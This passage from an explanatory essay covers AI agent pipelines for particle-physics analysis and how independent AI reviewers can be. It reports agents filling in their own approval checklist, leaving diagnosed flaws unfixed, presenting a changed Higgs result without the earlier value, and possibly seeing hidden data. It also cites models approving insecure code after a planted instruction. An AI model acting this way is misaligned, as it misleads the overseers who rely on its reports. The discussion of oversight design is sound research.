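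The fifth reviewer, the plot validator, applies fixed tests to the plotting code and the numbers behind the plots. Some tests check style, such as font sizes. Others raise a red flag if, for example, the number of events is negative, an efficiency is above 100%, a fit has not converged or a prediction has no uncertainty.

The arbiter reads all the comments, settles disagreements and can add findings. It then passes the work, sends it back or refers the problem to a person. It may change the severity a reviewer gave a finding, but it may not downgrade a red flag. The agents must fix every blocking problem before they go on. Most phases pass after one or two rounds, and a fixed limit prevents endless loops.

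Rules that make some objections impossible to overrule are a good idea, because nobody should be able to dismiss a negative number of events. But they catch only gross errors. LHCb's pion bug made an efficiency too low, but it would still have been between 0 and 100%. The particles that LHCb mistook for electrons produced a ratio of 0.85, which no automatic check would flag.

A fixed threshold can also let a real problem through. In one analysis of ALEPH data, the agents measured the Lund jet plane, a map of how the particles in a jet split off from one another. They tested their corrections on simulated data, where χ² divided by the number of independent data points should be about 1. They got 2.44, which is very unlikely to happen by chance with dozens of data points. The alarm threshold was 3, so they called the result marginal, added an uncertainty of 0.4% and continued. This probably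 did little harm, since the total uncertainty was 6%.

### The human gate

After partial unblinding, the pipeline stops until a physicist approves the next step. The agents fill in a checklist of seven conditions for this human gate:

- The background estimate passes its tests in every validation region.
- The agents have evaluated the systematic uncertainties, and the fit is stable.
- The expected results make physical sense.
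- The fit recovers injected signals.
- The 10% sample shows nothing unexpected.
- The arbiter has passed every review.
- The draft note is ready to publish except for the final numbers.

The physicist also receives a summary of the note, the reviewers' verdict, the main results from the 10% sample and links to the files. The physicist can approve full unblinding, request changes or stop the run.

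Most of these conditions resemble what human reviewers ask for before they let analysts unblind. But the agents fill in the checklist themselves, which is the weak point. A physicist could open the files and check them, but could also approve the agents' account of their work in a few minutes without checking.

The protocol is also not fully blind by Junk and Lyons's standard, which requires the final result to exclude the sample that analysts opened first. JFC's final fit uses all the data, including that first 10%.

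### How close the results came

The June version focuses on six analyses, which took about ten hours each. Moreno (2026) gave the same figure in a September talk, *From Prompts to Publications*. In March, single runs had taken between 2 hours 20 minutes and 13 hours 13 minutes, including all rounds of review, on a subscription that cost about $200 a month.

Moreno and colleagues compare nine of the agents' numbers with published values. The last column of this table gives the agents' uncertainty divided by the published uncertainty.

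| Quantity | Published | Agents | Difference (sigma) | Ratio of uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the Z boson (GeV) | 91.1885 ± 0.0031 | 91.164 ± 0.040 | −0.6 | 13 |
| Width of the Z boson (GeV) | 2.4951 ± 0.0043 | 2.451 ± 0.012 | −3.4 | 2.9 |
| Peak rate of Z decays to hadrons (nb) | 41.559 ± 0.058 | 42.47 ± 0.69 | +1.3 | 12 |
| Number of light neutrino types | 2.984 ± 0.008 | 2.86 ± 0.17 | −0.7 | 21 |
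| Share of hadronic Z decays to bottom quarks | 0.2158 ± 0.0014 | 0.214 ± 0.023 | −0.1 | 16 |
| Forward-backward asymmetry of bottom quarks | 0.0927 ± 0.0052 | 0.070 ± 0.025 | −0.9 | 4.9 |
| Weak mixing angle (sin²θ) | 0.2330 ± 0.0009 | 0.2369 ± 0.0047 | +0.8 | 5.2 |
| Strength of the strong force | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | 0.106 ± 0.020 | −0.6 | 22 |
| Higgs signal strength, one decay channel | 1.01 ± 0.41 | 1.20 ± 1.13 | +0.2 | 2.8 |

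Eight of the nine results agree with the published values within two sigma, which is impressive for ten hours' work. But agreement is easier when the uncertainties are large, and five of the agents' uncertainties are more than ten times the published ones. Badea, Maggi and colleagues, who used agents on the same kind of data, point out in *Agentic AI* (2026) that large uncertainties can hide an AI system's mistakes. This comparison would not reveal a 15% error in the agents' value for the strong force.

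The agents came within a factor of three of the published precision for only two quantities, and they got one of them wrong. Their value for the width of the Z boson, which is related to how quickly it decays, differed from the published value by 3.4 sigma. Chance would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about once in 1,500 measurements, so the agents almost certainly made an error or left out a source of uncertainty. The reviewers let the result through. The agents reported this value even though they could have looked up the right one, which suggests that they were not simply adjusting everything until it matched.

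The agents had no published result to compare with their measurement of the Lund jet plane. Moreno and colleagues believe it was the first such measurement in electron-positron collisions, and the first new particle physics measurement that an AI agent has produced autonomously. The agents found an average of 4.75 ± 0.22 splittings in each half of a collision. They checked this by correcting the data in several ways, and the results agreed within 0.7%. However, only one full simulation of the detector was available, so any fault in it would affect all these checks. Further evidence would have to come from another detector, and the agents have also analysed the Lund plane with DELPHI data.

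### What the reviewers caught and what stayed in

In March, Moreno and colleagues listed several real problems that AI reviewers had found. In the Higgs analysis, Z bosons decaying to muons had contaminated a background estimate. In another analysis, the strength of the strong force came out too high because the theoretical calculation was not precise enough. Some tests of the jet measurements had also failed.

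According to the June version, review also caught an overstated claim that the data ruled something out. The Lund-plane analysis shows how easily such a claim can arise when the theoretical uncertainties in predictions are left out. The agents compared their data with four predictions from standard simulation programs. Without those uncertainties, χ² per data point was between 6.9 and 14.7, which would suggest that the data clearly reject all four predictions. With the uncertainties included, it fell to between 0.9 and 1.5, and the published text does not claim to exclude any of the programs.

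The agents did not always fix the flaws they found. Moreno and colleagues call this pattern "correct diagnosis, deferred treatment". They write that a human analyst would have dealt with the contamination in the Higgs analysis before writing 55 pages around it. The agents also accepted an uncertainty of 5.6 on a Higgs signal strength expected to be 1, which made the measurement nearly useless.

In a third case, they ran a statistical test that required inverting a matrix with a condition number of 10¹⁹. The condition number measures how much small errors grow in such a calculation. Computers normally work with about 16 significant digits, so the result was meaningless.

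These AI reviewers apparently read the finished notes. If so, the flaws had already survived the pipeline's own rounds of review. The rule that agents must fix blocking problems works only if reviewers recognise them as blocking. Reviewers may underestimate a flaw that the note admits, because a list of limitations, though useful to readers, can make unfinished work look careful.

The agents also left in some "fully nonsensical" figures, because current models struggle to inspect plots visually. This is a serious weakness in a system that copies particle physics review, since human reviewers rely heavily on plots. Moreno and colleagues also think some questions needed a person who knew the detector. For example, the agents could not easily tell whether a muon veto's odd behaviour in the CMS data came from the file format or their own choices.

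By June, the uncertainty in the Higgs analysis had fallen from 5.6 to 1.13. Much of this improvement may be due to the physicists, who had changed the prompt. In March, they mainly asked for plots that showed the Higgs contribution. In June, they told the agents to sort the events into categories and fit them together, estimate one background from the data, and apply a tight veto against muons. The veto instruction, which appears twice, addresses the contamination that the reviewers had found in March.

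The physicists therefore seem to have completed the work the agents had left unfinished, by writing the remedy into the next prompt. They prompted the agents only once and gave no further help before the gate, so the run itself was still largely autonomous. But the improvement from March to June is not good evidence that AI review works without people.

### The Higgs result that changed after unblinding

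In the Higgs analysis, the agents looked for Higgs bosons that decay into two tau leptons, which are heavy relatives of the electron. They measured the signal strength, which is 1 if the Standard Model is right and 0 if the decay does not happen. Their first fit to the full unblinded data gave 0.34 ± 1.20. After a change to a background estimate, they got 1.20 ± 1.13.

The change brought the result closer to the expected value, which is what stopping bias would do. It is weak evidence of bias, though, because a change of that size in a random direction would have had an even chance of bringing the result closer. The first value also needed no rescuing. CMS had measured 1.01 ± 0.41 in the same channel, so the difference was

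$$\frac{1.01-0.34}{\sqrt{1.20^2+0.41^2}}\approx 0.5\ \text{sigma}$$

before the change and 0.16 sigma after it. Anyone would have called both of these good agreement.

The size of the change is more worrying. A decision about one background moved the signal strength by 0.86, nearly four times its statistical uncertainty of 0.23. When an analysis is this sensitive to a choice, it is particularly important that the choice is made before anyone sees the result.

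The strictest rule, under which a collaboration agrees in advance to accept whatever it finds, would have forbidden the change. STAR's rule would have allowed it only to correct a "mistake". A departure from the approved method, such as ignoring the prompt's instruction to take a background from the data, would count as a mistake, but a reasonable first estimate that could be improved would not.

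STAR also requires the original number to appear alongside the new one, with an explanation. Moreno and colleagues report both values in the main part of their June paper, but their table of results and the appendix that presents the Higgs analysis in full give only 1.20 ± 1.13. The agents wrote in the appendix that their result "lands directly on" the CMS measurement. The team has also archived this analysis as a separate document, whose readers would have no reason to suspect an earlier fit.

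The agreement also means less than the wording suggests. The uncertainties are so large that any value between about −0.2 and 2.2 would have been within one sigma of the CMS result, including zero, which would mean no signal.

The appendix relies heavily on an independent check, in which a second statistical program reproduced the fit and gave 1.17. This is useful evidence that the agents made no error in the fitting itself. But both programs used the same background estimates, so the second would presumably also have reproduced 0.34 if the agents had run it before the change.

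Moreno and colleagues describe no rule about what may change after full unblinding, and their workflow diagram shows human review and further iteration after the gate. Either an agent or a physicist could therefore have started the change. The project's GitHub page, JFC-MIT, links to a repository for the Higgs analysis. A complete history of the changes, with the reason for each, would show who started it. Such a history would be much easier to produce for agents than for people, whose discussions often go unrecorded.

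### Could the agents see the answer?

JFC's agents have a standing instruction to "never access signal region data until explicitly told unblinding is approved". A setting in a configuration file records whether a physicist has given approval, and the agent that performs the final fit must check that setting first. This should prevent a full fit from running by accident.

Moreno and colleagues do not report that any agent looked at the hidden events too early, but they also do not describe anything that would physically stop one from doing so. Much human blinding has the same weakness. It may be worse with agents, because the paper reports that they often ignore instructions buried in a long text. Keeping the hidden events in a file that agents have no permission to read until after the gate would remove the doubt and take little effort.

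Agents could still find the published answer when the data were hidden. The June prompt for the Higgs analysis cites the CMS paper *Evidence for the 125 GeV Higgs boson* (2014), which reported an excess of more than three sigma from all the tau channels combined. Agents also have to study published analyses in the first phase. CERN's open data site has a worked example of the same kind of search, using simplified files from the same 2012 collisions. The prompt for measuring the number of neutrino types with DELPHI data included the accepted value, 2.9840 ± 0.0082.

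A secret offset, like the one KTeV built into its fitting program, would have helped here. The agents would have seen only a disguised number, which they could not have compared with published values even if they knew them. A changed background estimate might still have moved the Higgs result, but nobody could have told whether it had moved closer to the published value.

The 10% sample also gave away more than it seems. In the final Higgs fit, the statistical uncertainty was 0.23 and the systematic uncertainty 1.10. A tenth of the data has a statistical uncertainty √10 times as large, or about 0.73. If the systematic uncertainty stays the same, a fit to the sample has a total uncertainty of

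$$\sqrt{0.73^2+1.10^2}\approx 1.3$$

compared with 1.13 for the full data. In practice it would be somewhat larger, because the data also help to constrain the backgrounds. Even so, whoever looked at the result from the sample already knew most of what the full data would reveal about the signal.

However, the category with the highest proportion of signal contained only 71 events, so a sample of a tenth of the data would have included about seven of them. That is too few to show whether the background estimate was right in that category.

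### What the experiment left out

Moreno and colleagues did not run JFC without its reviewers, so it is impossible to tell how much the review improved the results. The same model might have done nearly as well with one agent and a good prompt, or the first drafts might have been terrible and improved greatly through review.

They also ran each model only once. They acknowledge that the same prompt can lead to "markedly different" strategies and code from one run to the next. A difference between two models could therefore easily be luck. They chose the number of review rounds and the mix of reviewers by judgement, and suggest testing other combinations.

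A proper comparison would be feasible. Running six analyses ten times each with reviewers and ten times without would take 120 runs. At ten hours a run, that is 1,200 hours, or five days with ten runs at once. Physicists could then grade the notes without knowing which runs had reviewers. No collaboration could test human review this way, because it would need 120 teams of analysts.

### Systems that keep physicists closer

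Badea and colleagues supervised their agents much more closely. They used about 1.3 million collisions that ALEPH recorded in 1994 to measure thrust, which describes how closely the particles from a collision line up along a single direction. The agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, wrote all the analysis code and most of the paper's text. A physicist gave instructions, looked at the output and asked for changes, much as a supervisor would with a graduate student.

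A physicist had to approve each important decision before the team treated it as settled. These decisions included the event selection, the settings for correcting detector effects, the method for combining systematic uncertainties, and the interpretation of the result. Physicists also checked specific outputs at each stage. For example, they compared the number of events that passed each selection with ALEPH's published figures, and required that reversing the detector correction reproduce the original measurements.

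One of these checks revealed an unexpected excess of particles in one direction, which the team traced to a particular region of the detector. JFC's automatic checks might well have missed it, because they compare the data with the simulation in control regions and flag a discrepancy only if the ratio is below 0.5 or above 2. A reviewer agent could have noticed a smaller excess in a plot, but agents are not good at inspecting plots.

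Close supervision also made the checking less independent than an ARC's would be, because the physicists who checked the work had directed it. They also compared their results with ALEPH's published ones as they went along, which is sensible for a demonstration but would make a blind analysis impossible.

Gendreau-Distler, Le Pottier and colleagues gave agents less freedom in an earlier system, described in *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*. The agents wrote and corrected the code for a measurement of Higgs bosons that decay into two photons, using open ATLAS data. Conventional software fixed the order of the steps so that anyone could repeat the analysis exactly. According to Moreno and colleagues, planning an analysis with several steps was beyond the system's scope.

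Moreno and colleagues also describe *Agents of Discovery*, a 2025 paper by Diefenbacher and colleagues in which agents looked for anomalies in data from the LHC Olympics, a public challenge for testing search methods. Some agents came up with sensible strategies on their own and matched the best human methods. Diefenbacher and colleagues ran the agents repeatedly to measure how stable the results were, which is the kind of evidence JFC still lacks.

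In March, JFC was the only system in Moreno and colleagues' comparison that had several agents review the work. Other groups have started to use similar designs. The Aquila Consortium's *manticore-jfc* (2026), whose name suggests it descends from JFC, has agents plan, carry out and review studies of the structure of the nearby universe.

### Rules for analyses that agents produce

Moreno and colleagues want every AI-produced analysis to go through the same internal review as any other collaboration paper. In June they also urged collaborations to write specific protocols for such analyses, which suggests they knew of none in force. They describe a broader paper from February 2026, *Building an AI-native Research Ecosystem for Experimental Particle Physics* by Aarrestad and colleagues, as a high-level roadmap for bringing AI into the field.

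They propose extra scrutiny, including comparing the agents' selections with published ones, automatically testing the software against known results, and requiring someone to write a separate program for the most important results. They also want collaborations to state when AI was involved and who is responsible for the outcome.

The separate program seems the most valuable of these because it could expose errors like LHCb's pion bug, and agents could make it easy enough to do routinely.

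Agents could also produce far more analyses than people can review. Moreno and colleagues would welcome the increase, because progress would depend on physics ideas and human judgement instead of programming. But reviewers' time is already scarce. A single copy of JFC, running ten-hour analyses back to back, could produce about 17 drafts a week, roughly seven times CMS's publication rate in mid-2015.

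## Can AI reviewers be independent of the AI that did the work?

In the March version of JFC, every analyst and reviewer was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers were therefore close to an ARC made up of the analysts themselves with their memories of the work erased, which no collaboration would accept.

A physicist who did not work on an analysis also has different training, habits and memories from those who did. Developers of AI systems can introduce such differences one at a time. They can give the reviewer a fresh context, without the conversation that produced the work, and a role prompt, which is an instruction to act as, say, a sceptical referee. They can also give it different information, such as the cited papers, or use a different model, perhaps from another developer. JFC's reviewers had fresh contexts, different roles and partly different information, but they shared everything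 the model had learned in training.

### Leniency towards its own work

A model reviewing its own work could approve its mistakes for two reasons. Its earlier answer, still in its context, may bias its judgement, or it may repeat the same misunderstanding of the subject. Clearing the context can fix only the first problem.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured this influence in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each model rated the same piece of work in different settings, sometimes in the model's own part of the conversation and sometimes in a new conversation as material from a user. Much of the work was code meant to fix bugs in real software, so the researchers could check the ratings by running tests.

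When the model rated code in a new conversation, it rated a working fix above a broken one about 99% of the time. The figure fell to 92% when it gave the rating in the reply after the one containing the code, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply. The drop came mostly from inflated ratings for broken code. In one test, models were also five times as likely to approve insecure code that they had written after reading a planted malicious instruction. Letting the models reason for longer did not consistently help.

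Telling a model that it had written the work made little difference, so hiding the author's name would probably not help much. The bias was much weaker when the researchers put someone else's work in the model's part of the conversation. A developer who tests a reviewer on mistakes it didn't make may therefore overestimate how well it will catch its own. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

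JFC starts a new agent for each task, which should protect its reviewers from most of this bias. The exploration phase may be more exposed because the agents check their own work.

It is less clear that a fresh context helps a reviewer find more errors. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, documents and scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6, and had the same model review them. The model found 27% of the errors in a fresh session with only the finished piece, and 28% when it had the full history of how the piece was made. It raised somewhat fewer false alarms in the fresh session, but the overall difference could easily be due to chance.

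Song's firmest result is that reviewing in a fresh session worked better than a second look in the same session, although the two conditions also differed in the language of the review. A reviewer given the original instructions along with the finished piece found only 22% of the errors. The gap in overall score fell just short of statistical significance, but JFC's physics reviewer works in much the same way, so this would be worth testing properly.

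The study is small, and Song withdrew several claims from its first version after finding that the records of one run could not be verified. It may also have missed the bias it was meant to detect, because the model was searching for planted errors rather than its own, and Khullar and colleagues found little leniency towards work that came from elsewhere.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

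If a model has learned a wrong formula, a new copy of it will probably use the same formula, but a different model might not. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

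| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Some agreement on wrong answers is natural, because some are more tempting than others. Even two people from different schools might fall for the same one. But a reviewer is supposed to avoid such mistakes.

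Using models from different companies reduced agreement only slightly. In the Helm collection, two models agreed about 2 percentage points more when they came from the same company. In the Hugging Face collection, sharing a company added about 7 points and sharing an underlying architecture added about 8. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A pipeline developer who uses models from two companies may therefore get much less variety than expected.

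Kim and colleagues also used some models to mark the answers of others. A marker counts a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself, so the markers overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. This happens even without favouritism, so hiding which model wrote an answer would not prevent it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar pattern with a measure that corrects for chance. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. An older measure, which they built on, removes this effect by calculating

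$$k=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}$$

where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Suppose that two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. If they actually agree on 84%, then $k$ is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5, halfway between independence and complete overlap. Goel and colleagues refined this by treating two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by taking account of how confident each model was.

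The researchers then had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' actual accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this trend has continued, using a different model as the reviewer now adds less independence than it did in 2025.

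### How many reviewers is a panel worth?

Several studies from 2026 express this overlap as a number of independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth

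$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2. However many similar judges Kohli added, the total could never exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would have been expected. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel. This comparison slightly favors the single model, because nobody knows which model is best until they have the answers.

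*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) extended the test to 32 models, which were still worth only about two votes. The panel improved when some of the strongest models, which mostly duplicated one another, were replaced with weaker ones that made different mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten was worth 3.5 independent judges. It also reports that two judges trained in the same way from different random starting points had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using a different model therefore reduced the correlation by only about a third.

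These figures probably exaggerate how alike two reviewers of a physics analysis would be. Whether one sentence follows from another is partly a matter of convention, and models may all read sentences more literally than people do. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists literal reading as one possible reason why AI judges from different companies made the same grading errors. An error in a physics analysis, such as a missing factor of two in an efficiency, leaves less room for interpretation.

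### What AI reviewers find and miss

Planted errors give a more direct test. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce 713 flawed versions of machine learning papers, each with one inserted error that undermined a main claim. They discarded errors that a fresh copy of the same model could find easily. Five models then each listed up to ten suspicious passages per paper, in order of importance. GPT-5 did best, but its top choice was right only 9% of the time, and its full list contained the error in 39% of cases.

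*To Err Is Human*, the study that used GPT-5 to check 2,500 published AI papers, reports that the checker found 60% of 90 planted errors. People examined 316 of the mistakes it had flagged in published papers and confirmed 263. The other 53 were false alarms that remained after a second GPT-5 pass meant to remove them. This kind of filtering can make a report more reliable, but it can't recover errors that the first pass missed.

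Later tests used newer models. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026). For *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in astrophysics and machine learning papers and ran twelve review systems on them. One was their own, Skepthical, which combines models from three developers with tools that check mathematics, numbers and citations.

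| Test | Planted errors | Best system | Share found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 713, machine learning | GPT-5 | 39% | Not measured |
| *To Err Is Human* | 90, AI | GPT-5 checker | 60% | 17% of flags |
| Litvak | 100, psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177, astrophysics | Skepthical | 71% | 3% of flags |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180, machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 81% | 13% of flags |

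The rise from 39% to 81% does not measure progress, because the errors differ in difficulty; Zubeldia and colleagues included typos, for example. The false-alarm rates aren't strictly comparable either. In *To Err Is Human*, people judged the flags, while Zubeldia and colleagues used a mix of AI judges and automatic checks and counted only clearly false flags. Still, the best systems did well compared with the medical referees who found between a quarter and a third of serious planted errors.

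Some planted errors are not actually errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a manual check of 40 of its planted errors, which found 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 wrong. A perfect reviewer would therefore score below 100% on a test like this.

Seven of Litvak's errors were missed by every system, and in all seven Litvak had deleted something from the paper. In one case, the deleted text included a statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Reviewers of a physics analysis have the same difficulty noticing a source of background that nobody has mentioned.

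Mathematical objections were the most likely to be false. Zubeldia and colleagues judged that 30% of the leading systems' mathematical objections to the astrophysics papers were false, as were 67% of those to the machine learning papers, compared with 3% of the systems' general objections. A physicist who gets many false objections to equations may start to skip all such objections, including the correct ones.

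### Better instructions and other information

Zubeldia and colleagues also varied the reviewers' instructions. Given a one-sentence instruction to write a report as a journal referee, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% of the astrophysics errors. With a 471-word prompt that listed the kinds of error to look for, it found 53%, but the share of false alarms rose from 1% to 19%. With nearly 6,000 words of detailed instructions, it found no more errors overall, but the share of false alarms fell to 5%.

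Giving the model a role was therefore a poor substitute for telling it what to check. JFC's prompts assign a role and also specify the checks, which its critical reviewer works through row by row in the guidance. Better instructions make a reviewer more thorough, but they don't make it more independent, because even with an excellent checklist, a copy of the analyst's model can misunderstand an item in the same way the analyst did.

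Access to other information helped when the model did not already know the subject. In astrophysics, Skepthical, which must fetch and read the cited papers, found 47% of the wrong citations, while no other system found more than 27%. One of the other systems, the coding agent Claude Code, could have fetched the papers but never did. Skepthical's advantage disappeared in machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better. When Claude Code had detailed instructions, it wrote short programs to check calculations, and it found more numerical and mathematical errors in astrophysics than the same model without tools.

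A reviewer can also work out the answer without seeing the analysts' solution. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics that would each typically take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than any in the tests of planted errors, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3.

At first, the model seemed to have got several more problems wrong. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every such case the model's answer was right. The model had done the calculations itself rather than review the experts' work, and the disagreements showed the experts where to look.

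This sort of check might have exposed LHCb's pion bug. But if the model and the expert had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have looked further. That risk must be greater when both calculations come from the same model, though *TheoPhysEval* did not test this. The method also needs a problem with one definite answer, and many choices in an analysis don't have one.

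### One reviewer, several copies or several models

Kohli's nine judges had to vote, so five models that were wrong could outvote one that was right. Reviewers don't need a majority, because the analysts can fix a real error even if only one reviewer finds it. Pooling the reviewers' findings therefore makes better use of their differences than voting does, provided that somebody can identify the false alarms.

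Zubeldia and colleagues found that different systems often caught different errors. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 71% of the planted errors and Claude Code 61%, and the correlation between their results was only 0.27. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the shares of errors that each one missed and $r$ is the correlation, the share that both missed is

$$m_1m_2+r\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}\approx 0.17$$

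Together, the two would therefore have found about 83%. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 89%, so the overlap removed some of the benefit of using both, but not most of it.

Litvak's results were similar. The best single model found 71 errors, while all the general-purpose models together found 91. Rerunning the same model found no more errors, though Litvak gives no detailed figures for the reruns and notes that different settings might have produced more variety.

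Pooling reviews from several models gives physicists many more comments to read. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 errors. The nine versions of general-purpose models in Litvak's results made more than 3,200 comments in total. Many were presumably duplicates, and nobody checked how many were correct. Running all nine cost about $1.90 a paper, which is very little compared with the value of the time a physicist would need to read 320 comments on one paper.

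A different model also has to be good enough at finding errors. Xi and colleagues had models plant errors, discarded those that a fresh copy of the same model could find, and tested reviewers on the rest. Of the errors that GPT-5 had planted and then missed, GPT-5 found 31% on a second search, and the best model from another developer found 28%. Of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had planted and missed, Gemini found 23% on a second search and GPT-5 found 44%. The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than whether it was a different model. However, the second search was scored more leniently, so the first search may have found some of these errors but been scored as missing them.

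Using a mix of models is less useful when one is far ahead of the others. In *TheoPhysEval*, GPT-6 Astra with web access solved every problem that any other model solved, so adding the other models to a panel with it could not have increased the number of problems solved.

None of these studies compared one reviewer, several copies of it and several different models on the same budget. Litvak comes closest. Running all nine versions cost about as much as running GPT-5.5 six times. Since three runs added nothing, six would probably not have matched the mixed group. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare Skepthical with an equally expensive group of models from one developer.

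A single GPT-5.5 call with the 471-word prompt caught almost as many errors as Skepthical, with 69% against 71% in astrophysics and 76% against 77% in machine learning. But 17% of its flags in astrophysics and 21% in machine learning were false, compared with 3% and 4% of Skepthical's. Skepthical may therefore be worth its cost mainly because people can trust its objections.

### Which kinds of separation help?

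The strongest evidence is that reviewers are less lenient in a fresh context, and that it helps to make them consult information the model lacks. Starting a fresh context takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to let an agent approve its own work in the same conversation that produced it. It is still uncertain whether a fresh context also helps the reviewer find more errors.

Using different models as reviewers has a measured benefit when they pool their findings, but little or none when they vote. A further benefit from using models from different developers is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Kim and colleagues found a small reduction in shared wrong answers, but none of the tests with planted errors separates the effect of changing the developer from that of changing the model.

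Role prompts have the weakest support, because the measured gains came from telling reviewers what to check. A reviewer told to act as a hostile referee may just raise more objections. Zubeldia and colleagues did not test different personalities with the same checklist.

None of these experiments included errors like LHCb's pion bug or OPERA's loose cable, which were not visible in the documents reviewers read. Even nine models from seven developers would have missed those errors if they had read only those documents.

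## Which stages could a multi-agent research pipeline adopt?

In a multi-agent pipeline, software controls which agent can open which file and when, so it can enforce review rules that collaborations mostly trust their members to follow. Several research teams outside physics built such controls in 2026, and one measured their effect.

A hypothetical machine-learning study shows how the stages would work together. Agents test whether filtering low-quality web pages out of the training data improves a small language model. They train five models at each of four filter strengths and five with no filter, for a total of 25. The five models in each group have different random seeds, which set the starting values and the order of the data. The agents compare the models on validation questions, which they may use as often as they like. A custodian (a person or program outside the agents' control)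 keeps 2,000 test questions on a separate machine, and nobody else sees them.

| Stage | Working agents see | Reviewing agents see | The approver sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Training data, validation questions | The plan | The plan and any objections |
| Training | Validation scores | Code, settings and logs | Requests to depart from the plan |
| Freeze | Final code and data | The same files and a rerun | Open objections, results of automatic checks |
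| Test | Test scores, once | The same scores at the same time | The same scores |
| Release | Draft and comments | Draft, answers and changed files; one new reader sees only the draft | Everything, including changes since the last approval |

### Approving the plan first

STAR's council accepted the blinding procedure before the collider produced any of the data. In the filter study, the plan would fix the filters, the number of seeds and the criterion for success. The criterion could be, for example, that the filter that does best on the validation questions scores at least 1.5 percentage points higher on the test than using no filter. Software can block training until a person approves the plan, then compare every run with it.

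Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026) worked this way with agents in *LoopTitan* to study a real question, whether language models benefit from passing data through the same layers twice. Each plan listed the models to compare, the settings they had to share, the criteria for an answer and a budget of processor time. A program checked each run's recorded settings and ignored the agents' reports. In one study, the team published the plan at 10:28 and had all eight runs going by 13:42, so approval need not cause much delay.

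That study also shows that a plan can't ensure a result is more than noise. The team predicted that one change would lower a model's error score by more than 2 units. With one seed the score fell by 4.0, so the prediction held. Over three seeds the average fall was 1.4, which was within the noise. The 2-unit threshold came from older code, but the 4.0 fall also exceeded the correct noise limit for a single seed, which was 3.7. Registering the prediction stopped anyone from moving the threshold afterwards, but somebody still had to ask for more seeds.

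Registering predictions before an experiment makes failed ones harder to hide. *Hearsay* (2026) reports that 45 of 59 predictions about its later experiments held as written, and lists those that did not. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, wants conferences, journals and funders to make preregistration standard for experiments on AI agents. Agents could still run an experiment in secret and register it only if it works. Under the protocol that Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) propose in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, every audit that starts uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if nobody finishes it. This rule works only if someone other than the researchers records each start.

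### Hiding results by permission

JFC's agents had a standing instruction not to look at the hidden data. In the filter study, the agents have no access to the custodian's machine, so they can't see the hidden data. They submit their models and get the test scores once.

This prevents them from choosing a filter by its test score. Suppose the scores of models that differ only in their seeds have a standard deviation of one point. The average of five such models then has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so even if none of the four filters did anything, the highest-scoring one would appear about half a point better than it was.

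*rTaste* (2026) describes a similar separation, in which a research agent registers an experiment, a different model writes the code, and the final evaluation runs on a fresh machine. Ning and colleagues want an independent authority to hold the hidden test, though in their trials they collected and replayed the records themselves.

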